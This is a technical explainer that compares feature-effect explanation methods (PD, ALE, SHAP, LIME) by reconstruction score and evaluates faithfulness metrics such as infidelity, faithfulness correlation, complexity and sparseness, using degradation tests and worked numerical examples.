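Selbæk and Hammer compared the four methods on their 13 real datasets. The table gives the average reconstruction scores. The last row is a control in which they binned the model's own predictions instead of an explanation.

| Source of the curves | Curves added as they are | One fitted coefficient per curve |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
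| PD | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Model's own predictions | not reported | 0.781 |

SHAP led PD by 0.096 and was ahead on 12 of the 13 datasets (p = 0.019 after correction for multiple comparisons). PD and ALE did not differ significantly (a gap of 0.011, p = 0.78), and LIME was clearly last. On the five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP scored slightly below PD every time, by 0.005 on average. The theory predicts this, because when features are independent the interaction shares average to zero and only add noise to a curve that PD estimates directly.

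Most of SHAP's lead over PD comes from the scale of its curves. The lead shrinks from 0.096 to 0.018 once each curve has its own coefficient. One likely reason is that the SHAP values of each real row must add up to that row's prediction, which keeps their overall size in line with the model. PD curves have no such constraint and can be too steep, as with x1·(x1 − x2), where PD scores −7.6. LIME's curves are too flat because its fitting procedure shrinks the local slopes, and rescaling them raises LIME's score by more than 0.2.

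The control tests whether binning alone could explain SHAP's lead. Binned predictions estimate the conditional average, so each curve includes the effects of correlated features, and adding the curves would count the same variation several times. Selbæk and Hammer therefore scored the control only with fitted coefficients. It did worse than PD, ALE and SHAP for all four kinds of model, and they conclude that SHAP's advantage comes from the SHAP values, not the binning.

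That conclusion is only partly right. The control shows that binning an arbitrary quantity isn't enough, but it doesn't test the lead of 0.096, which comes from the unfitted curves. Binning also contributes to SHAP's score. In the running example, the main effect inside the SHAP value is the PD curve, and the whole improvement comes from averaging the interaction share over real cases.

They also compared two versions of TreeSHAP, the fast SHAP algorithm for tree models, and found a difference of only 0.0004. This is weak evidence about marginal and conditional averages in general, because the version they label conditional relies on the number of training rows in each branch, the same shortcut that can give different answers for two trees with identical predictions.

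It is less clear why ALE did no better than PD. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that dependence between features helps ALE and interactions hurt it, but they haven't tested this. In the running example, ALE beats PD exactly when an interaction and a correlation occur together. Noise in the 20 intervals is another possible cause.

### Does a higher score mean a more faithful curve?

Suppose the model is f = x1 and the dataset also contains x2, which has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The PD and ALE curves for x2 are both flat, because changing x2 never changes a prediction, and their explainability Υ is 0. The conditional average for x2 is 0.9·x2, and its Υ is 0.9² = 0.81. Choosing the curve with the highest Υ would therefore select the conditional average, which wrongly suggests that the model uses x2.

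Scoring a whole set of curves doesn't fully solve this. For the same model, the conditional version of SHAP gives smoothed curves of about 0.6·x1 and 0.45·x2. Together they score 0.96, even though they attribute nearly half of the effect to x2, which the model never uses. The PD curves score higher, at 1.

PD curves don't always score highest. Suppose a model predicts the price of a plot of land from its length times its width, and the dataset also has an area column that the model doesn't use. If length and width are independent, each with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 3, the PD curves score 0.957 because they miss the interaction. A single straight line in area scores 1, so the best additive summary of the predictions is a curve for a feature the model doesn't use.

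The reconstruction score measures how well a set of curves describes predictions for cases like those in the data, but not whether each curve belongs to the right feature. A simple way to test this is to give the explanation method a column that the model never receives, strongly correlated with one that it does. PD, ALE and marginal SHAP should all return a flat curve for that column. A method whose curve isn't flat shouldn't get credit for a high score.

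Raskutti and colleagues go further, arguing that benchmarks should compare only methods that share the same notion of an irrelevant feature. Selbæk and Hammer's ranking is still useful for the task they set, reproducing predictions with single-feature curves, but it doesn't measure how accurately the methods show the effect of changing a feature.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have long disagreed about whether SHAP values should give any credit to a feature the model doesn't use, a dispute that *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the indirect influence debate. Some researchers want an explanation to reveal influence that reaches the model through correlated features. Others find it paradoxical to credit a feature that can't change the output.

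The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all uses, because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the marginal version runs the model on cases that never occur and can give correlated features implausibly large values.

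The loan and gene tests by Chen and colleagues are the best case for each side. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change this bank's decision, so the explanation needs to be true to the model. Changing a feature that the bank's model ignores can't help, however strongly it correlates with one that the model uses.

A researcher choosing genes for further tests cares about the natural mechanism, and doesn't want to drop a gene just because one of several equally good models happened to use a correlated gene instead.

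Chen and colleagues also show how the conditional version could help detect bias. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was in the data but not in the model. The marginal version gave it no credit, while the conditional version gave it some because it correlates with the features in the model. In the same way, the conditional version could give credit to a sensitive attribute that a company left out of its model, if the model uses proxies for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of correlations would also find such proxies.

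There is often another way to get the same benefit, which weakens the argument for being true to the data. For the gene problem, Chen and colleagues also tried the elastic net, a regression method that spreads its weights over correlated genes. A marginal explanation of that model can then divide the credit among those genes while staying true to the model.

The conditional version also needs an estimate of how the features depend on one another. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that this requires conditional distributions for arbitrary subsets of the features, and 20 features have about a million subsets. An error in estimating the dependence changes the explanation even if the model stays the same. Recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default.

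*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a compromise that splits each Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to feature dependence. For the model f = x1, the credit for x2 would fall entirely in the dependence part, so it could inform readers without suggesting that the model uses x2.

The same choice applies to curves. The table shows how much the answers differ in the running example at x1 = 2 with ρ = 0.9.

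| Question | Suitable curve | Slope at x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How does the average prediction change if x1 changes for everyone and nothing else does? | PD curve | 2 |
| How does the model respond to small changes in x1 among cases that are already near this value? | ALE curve | 3.8 |
| How does the response differ between recognisable groups? | Subgroup PD curves | 3.3 for the quarter with the highest x2 |
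| How do predictions differ between cases with different values of x1? | Conditional average | 6.5 |

Smoothed SHAP curves are useful for someone who wants plots that add up to roughly the right prediction for typical cases. An additive model fitted directly to the predictions may do this better, but its curves must also be checked with the unused-feature test. The loan applicant doesn't need any of these averages if the bank can supply the ICE curve for their application, restricted to realistic values.

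## Checking the score against other faithfulness tests

The reconstruction score, which measures how well the summed curves reproduce the model, is one of dozens of faithfulness scores. Most of the others take attributions as input, meaning one number per feature for a single prediction, such as a set of SHAP values. Selbæk and Hammer computed five of these scores on the same curves and models they used for their own score, then deliberately damaged the curves to see which scores got worse.

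### From a curve to attributions

The additive surrogate evaluates each centred PD curve at the observation's own value for that feature, which gives one attribution per feature. Herbinger and colleagues call this attribution the feature's pure effect because it leaves out interactions.

One of the five metrics is a correlation, which needs at least three features to be informative, so this section adds one to the example model:

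f(x1, x2, x3) = 2·x1 + x2 + x1·x2 + 2·x3

The three features are independent and standard normal, and their centred PD curves are 2·x1, x2 and 2·x3. For an observation with x1 = 1.5, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, the curves give 3, 1 and 2, which add up to 6. The prediction is 7.5 and the average prediction is 0, so the sum is 1.5 too low because it leaves out the interaction.

Each of these readings is a contribution, meaning the part of the prediction's distance from the average that the curve assigns to one feature. Some metrics instead need slopes, which describe how fast the prediction changes with the feature. The three curves have slopes of 2, 1 and 2. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) warn that the two kinds of attribution capture different things and need separate comparisons.

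### The five metrics

**Infidelity**, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, tests whether the attributions predict how the model responds to random changes I in the features. With a_j for the attribution of feature j,

infidelity = E[(I_1·a_1 + … + I_p·a_p − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

A perfect explanation scores 0, and the score has no upper limit. Suppose the changes are independent and normal with standard deviation 0.2. At the example observation, the model's output changes by 3·I_1 + 2.5·I_2 + 2·I_3 − I_1·I_2. The PD slopes predict 2·I_1 + I_2 + 2·I_3, so the infidelity is 0.13.

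*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proposes **faithfulness correlation**. This test takes many feature subsets of the same size and replaces each with baseline values, such as the training means. It then correlates the fall in the prediction with the sum of the subset's attributions. With single features and a baseline of 0, the predictions in the example fall by 4.5, 2.5 and 2, and the attributions are 3, 1 and 2. The correlation is 0.76 rather than 1, even though the PD curves are exact, because of the interaction.

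**Max-sensitivity** is the largest change in the attributions when the observation moves by at most a small distance r:

max-sensitivity = max of ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

With r = 0.1, it is 0.2 in the example, because the steepest curves have slope 2. Lower values are better, but Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes gets a perfect 0, even if it is useless.

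**Complexity**, also from Bhatt and colleagues, measures how evenly the attributions spread over the features. Let s_j be the absolute attribution of feature j divided by the sum of all the absolute attributions. Then

complexity = −(s_1·ln s_1 + … + s_p·ln s_p)

The entropy of the features' shares ranges from 0, when one feature has the entire total, to ln p, when all p features have equal shares. In the example, the shares are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, so the entropy is 1.01 out of a possible 1.10.

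**Sparseness** measures the opposite property with the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest,

sparseness = 1 − (2/p)·[s_1·(p − 0.5) + s_2·(p − 1.5) + … + s_p·0.5]

This gives 0.22 in the example. Equal shares would give 0, and higher values mean that fewer features carry the explanation.

Only infidelity and faithfulness correlation compare the attributions with the model's response. The other three can give a wrong explanation a perfect score. For example, Bhatt and colleagues consider the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1) for the same prediction. Both have a complexity of 0, although they name different features, and their average has the highest complexity possible.

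The scales also make comparisons between datasets difficult. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) computes such metrics on 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 features. The maximum complexity is 1.4 for the dataset with the fewest features and 7.5 for the one with the most.

### How far the metrics agree

Selbæk and Hammer correlated the reconstruction score with each metric in two ways. The pooled correlation ranks every combination of dataset, model, explanation method and split together. The within-cell correlation ranks only the four methods (PD, ALE, SHAP and LIME) within each cell, meaning one dataset, model and split, and is then averaged over 1,040 cells.

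| Metric | Pooled | Within cells |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.628 | 0.452 |
| Infidelity | 0.120 | 0.433 |
| Sparseness | 0.190 | 0.012 |
| Complexity | −0.090 | 0.003 |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.237 | 0.035 |

The within-cell figures better reflect an analyst's choice between explanations of one model. Pooled figures can be high just because some models are hard to explain by any method. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their score belongs to the same family as faithfulness correlation and infidelity.

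The correlation of 0.433 with infidelity may not show agreement. Lower infidelity is better, and the paper doesn't mention reversing its sign before computing the correlations. If the sign wasn't reversed, methods with better reconstruction scores tended to have worse infidelity. The pooled correlations for complexity and sparseness have opposite signs, as one would expect from unreversed values, since complexity usually falls when sparseness rises.

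Some disagreement is inevitable, because the metrics test different claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight faithfulness criteria in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs, the response that counts as favourable, and the way the results are combined. They prove that three well-known criteria, infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An explanation scores well on comprehensiveness if removing the features it names lowers the prediction a lot, and on sufficiency if keeping only those features lowers it little. If a model refuses a loan when either of two conditions holds, and an applicant meets both, an explanation that names only one is sufficient but not comprehensive.

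They argue that the right criterion depends on the intended use, and give the example of a bank that must tell a rejected applicant its main reasons. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would help this applicant more than correcting either item on the notice.

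A PD curve instead describes an average over the population. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation compare it with the model's response at one observation at a time, so even an exact curve scores worse when the model has interactions that averaging removes, as in the correlation of 0.76 above. Interactions also lower the reconstruction score, but a theorem shows that the shortfall is due to interaction when features are independent.

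### Damaging an explanation on purpose

Metrics can be tested on pairs of explanations where the better one is known in advance. Selbæk and Hammer made such pairs as follows:

1. Compute the curves for a model with one of the four explanation methods.
2. Make three noisy copies. Measure each curve's amplitude, the standard deviation of its heights, and add random noise of 0.5, 1 or 2 times that amplitude.
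3. Make a fourth copy with shuffled heights, as in the earlier check of the reconstruction score.
4. Compute each metric for the intact curves and for every damaged copy, reading the curves at held-out observations where the metric needs attributions.
5. Record whether the intact curves got the better score, in the direction that the metric's inventors specify.
6. Average the results within each of the 13 datasets, then across datasets. A metric that guesses would be right half the time.

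They damaged the explanation rather than the data because noise in the data could change which explanation is correct. The table gives the share of comparisons each metric got right.

| Metric | Average | Shuffled | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 |
| Reconstruction score | 0.967 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 |
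| Max-sensitivity | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| Infidelity | 0.738 | 0.347 | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 |
| Sparseness | 0.346 | 0.291 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 |
| Complexity | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 |

The reconstruction score did slightly worse than faithfulness correlation, but the difference isn't significant (p = 0.37), and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that their score is better.

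Complexity and sparseness usually gave the damaged curves the better score. Selbæk and Hammer explain that noise tends to inflate the attribution of whichever feature it happens to favour, which concentrates the explanation. Noise can't account for the whole result, because shuffled curves have no added noise and got the better score most often on both metrics. Correlated features may be part of the reason. They tend to be extreme in the same rows, so their readings from the intact curves are large together, and shuffling makes the shares of the attribution more uneven. Whatever the cause, a good complexity or sparseness score is no evidence of faithfulness. *xai_evals* (2025), a software package for evaluating explanations, describes high sparseness only as a sign that the explanation is minimal.

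### Why infidelity failed on shuffled curves

According to Selbæk and Hammer, infidelity is largely a test of magnitude, and shuffling keeps the magnitudes. A more specific possibility is that they did not convert the readings from the curve, which are contributions, into the slopes that infidelity with small random changes needs. They do not mention a conversion when they describe their settings.

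In the three-feature example, the average infidelity over all observations is 0.08 with the PD slopes and 0.80 with the contributions. Contributions from shuffled curves score about 0.68, better than the 0.80 from intact curves, because interpolating between shuffled heights makes the contributions smaller. Noise makes them larger and raises infidelity to 0.86 at half the amplitude and 1.76 at twice the amplitude. The published results show the same pattern, with infidelity detecting noise more reliably as the noise increased but failing on shuffled curves.

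This would also be consistent with a positive correlation between unreversed infidelity and the reconstruction score. LIME's curves are too flat, so their contributions are small, which would give them both low infidelity and the lowest reconstruction scores.

If this is the cause, the metric failed because of how it was applied. A shuffled curve has very large slopes, so infidelity computed from them would readily show the damage. Anyone who uses infidelity on PD curves should therefore either take the slope of each curve at the observation, or replace features with baseline values and compare the change in the model's prediction with the sum of those features' contributions.

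### What the degradation test can't settle

Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their test damages curves and that some metrics use attributions derived from those curves. Damaging SHAP values before smoothing them into curves might produce a different ranking. The reconstruction score is most closely connected to the test because it adds up the curves that the noise alters.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that metrics based on altered inputs may simply favour explanation methods that alter inputs in the same way. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) has a possible example. Three explanation methods that removed data columns in the same way as the fidelity metric got nearly the same scores, while a fourth, which shuffled columns instead, got very different scores.

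A bigger problem is that every kind of damage in the test makes the curves rougher. Max-sensitivity was right 95.8% of the time without comparing any curve with the model's predictions, because steep jumps between neighbouring points raise it. Even a measure of readability would probably pass the test. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) defines one such measure, the fluctuation ratio, as the share of grid points at which a PD curve changes direction. It is 0 for a straight line and about 2/3 for a shuffled one.

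Smooth damage is a harder test. The table shows how three kinds of smooth damage affect the three-feature example. Infidelity uses slopes and is averaged over all observations. Faithfulness correlation and max-sensitivity are calculated only for the observation used above.

| Curves | Reconstruction score | Faithfulness correlation | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
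| Every curve at half its height | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Every curve upside down | −2.70 | −0.76 | 0.20 | 1.52 |
| Curves for x1 and x2 exchanged | 0.70 | −0.98 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Max-sensitivity misses all three, and its score improves when the curves are too flat. Faithfulness correlation misses the halved curves because correlation ignores scale. Ignoring scale matters in practice because most of SHAP's lead over PD in the reconstruction score came from the scale of the curves.

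The damage is also large. The mildest noise in the test, at half the amplitude, would lower the example's reconstruction score from 0.90 to about 0.75. SHAP's lead over PD on real data was only 0.096, so detecting such noise doesn't show that a metric can rank two reasonable explanations correctly. Faithfulness correlation and the reconstruction score both passed easily, but their within-cell correlation is only 0.452, so they must often disagree about which of the four methods is best.

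### Tests with known answers

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested fidelity metrics on models simple enough to explain exactly. They trained decision trees to predict a number from images of circles, squares and crosses. Each tree reaches its prediction by checking a sequence of pixels, so they took those pixels as the true explanation, weighted by how much each check helped the tree separate the training data. A reliable metric should give this explanation a perfect score.

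The study used two sets of 52,000 images, one with black backgrounds and one with photographic textures. The metrics replaced parts of each image, which usually produces stranger images when the background is textured. Besides infidelity and faithfulness correlation, the study tested the faithfulness estimate, which alters one region at a time, and region perturbation, which removes regions in order of importance.

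| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use. That is probably too strong, because their true explanation lists the pixels the tree checked, while the metrics measure how the prediction changes when pixels change. If a checked pixel is already black, blacking it out changes nothing, so a metric can score below 1 even when it works correctly.

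The drop from 0.787 to 0.298 is harder to dismiss because the two trees predicted about equally well and the explanations came from the same procedure. Changing the background was enough to make an equally good explanation look far worse.

This is consistent with the 98% that faithfulness correlation achieved in the degradation test, where the metric only had to rank two explanations of the same model on the same data. Anything that lowered both scores equally left the ranking unchanged. The metric's absolute value means much less, and a faithfulness correlation of 0.5 on one dataset may reflect a better explanation than 0.7 on another. Pereira and colleagues also found that differences between datasets, such as their complexity and feature distributions, seemed to affect explanation scores more than whether the models predicted correctly.

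*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports an earlier study by Richard Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with one another, and the best method by one metric was often the worst by another. The paper recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree, which is sensible if each metric measures faithfulness in some form. Including complexity or sparseness in an average of these metrics would make the average a worse measure of faithfulness.

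### Retraining the model without features

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for remove and retrain, in 2019 as a test for image classifiers. It removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall steeply. The new model is trained on data with those features missing, so it doesn't have to extrapolate as the original model would if given the altered inputs.

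ROAR measures whether the removed features carry information that the remaining features can't replace, which no curve score does. But its result describes the data more than the original model. Suppose the outcome is x1, the model predicts exactly x1, and x2 has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. After x1 is removed, a new model can still explain 81% of the variance using x2. The small loss makes x1 look unimportant, although the original model used only x1.

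ROAR also uses only the ranking of the features. If the ranking comes from the size of each curve, turning all the curves upside down doesn't change the ROAR result. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common form because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

ROAR may not distinguish much between attribution methods on tabular data. *AGOP-IxG*, a 2026 paper that proposes a new attribution method, reports ROAR results on real data in which the methods ended up within about 1.7% AUC of each other. Its main evaluation uses synthetic data with known attributions, because the true attributions for real data are unknown.

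### Asking people to predict the model

Selbæk and Hammer describe the reconstruction score as an automated version of simulatability, a test of whether people can predict a model's output from its explanation. In a typical experiment, one group sees the explanation and another doesn't, and both predict the model's output for new cases. The difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps. The second group is essential because people can often guess what a house price model will predict from what they know about houses. Munoz and colleagues mention that researchers can also time the answers.

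Tests with people show whether a person can read the curves and combine them. The reconstruction score is based on the assumption that they can. If the score is high but people do poorly, that suggests there are too many curves or the curves are hard to read. If both results are poor, the curves leave out too much.

Experiments with people are expensive, and most researchers skip them. Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of about 300 papers on new explanation methods, where one in seven papers included a user study and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

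The paper's own metric, AXE, is a substitute that needs less computation. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how accurately the model's prediction for one row can be recovered from the other rows using those features alone. AXE uses only real rows, so the model's behaviour at unrealistic inputs can't affect the score directly. The reconstruction score is also computed only on real rows, but the PD curves it adds up may depend on unrealistic ones.

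AXE ignores the shapes of the curves, and it has the same trouble with correlated features as ROAR does. If x2 is an exact copy of x1 and the model uses only x1, an explanation that wrongly names x2 recovers the predictions as well as one that names x1. The unused-feature test from the previous section would catch this mistake.

### Running the degradation test on another metric

Anyone with a model, its PD curves and some held-out rows can test a metric this way:

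1. Decide which direction of the metric is better, and whether it needs contributions or slopes. Check both on a linear model, where the right answer is obvious.
2. Compute the metric for the intact curves.
3. Make noisy copies at 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 times each curve's amplitude. The two smallest levels are closer to the differences between real explanation methods.
4. Make a shuffled copy and three smooth ones: every curve at half its height, every curve upside down, and two important features with their lists of heights exchanged.
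5. Compute the metric for each copy without refitting anything. Use the same rows and the same random changes as for the intact curves, so that chance affects both equally.
6. Repeat the random kinds of damage about 100 times, and count how often the intact curves get the better score. Count ties as half. With 100 repetitions, a share of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.03.
7. Report each kind of damage separately. Infidelity's average of 0.738 would have hidden its failure on shuffled curves.

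The fluctuation ratio is a useful control when run through the same steps. If it detects the noise as often as the metric does, the noisy copies show only that the metric responds to roughness, and the smooth copies become the more important evidence. For a metric meant for SHAP or LIME, a second run should damage the attributions before turning them into curves. A test on several datasets should average the results within each dataset first, because repeated splits of one dataset share most of their rows.
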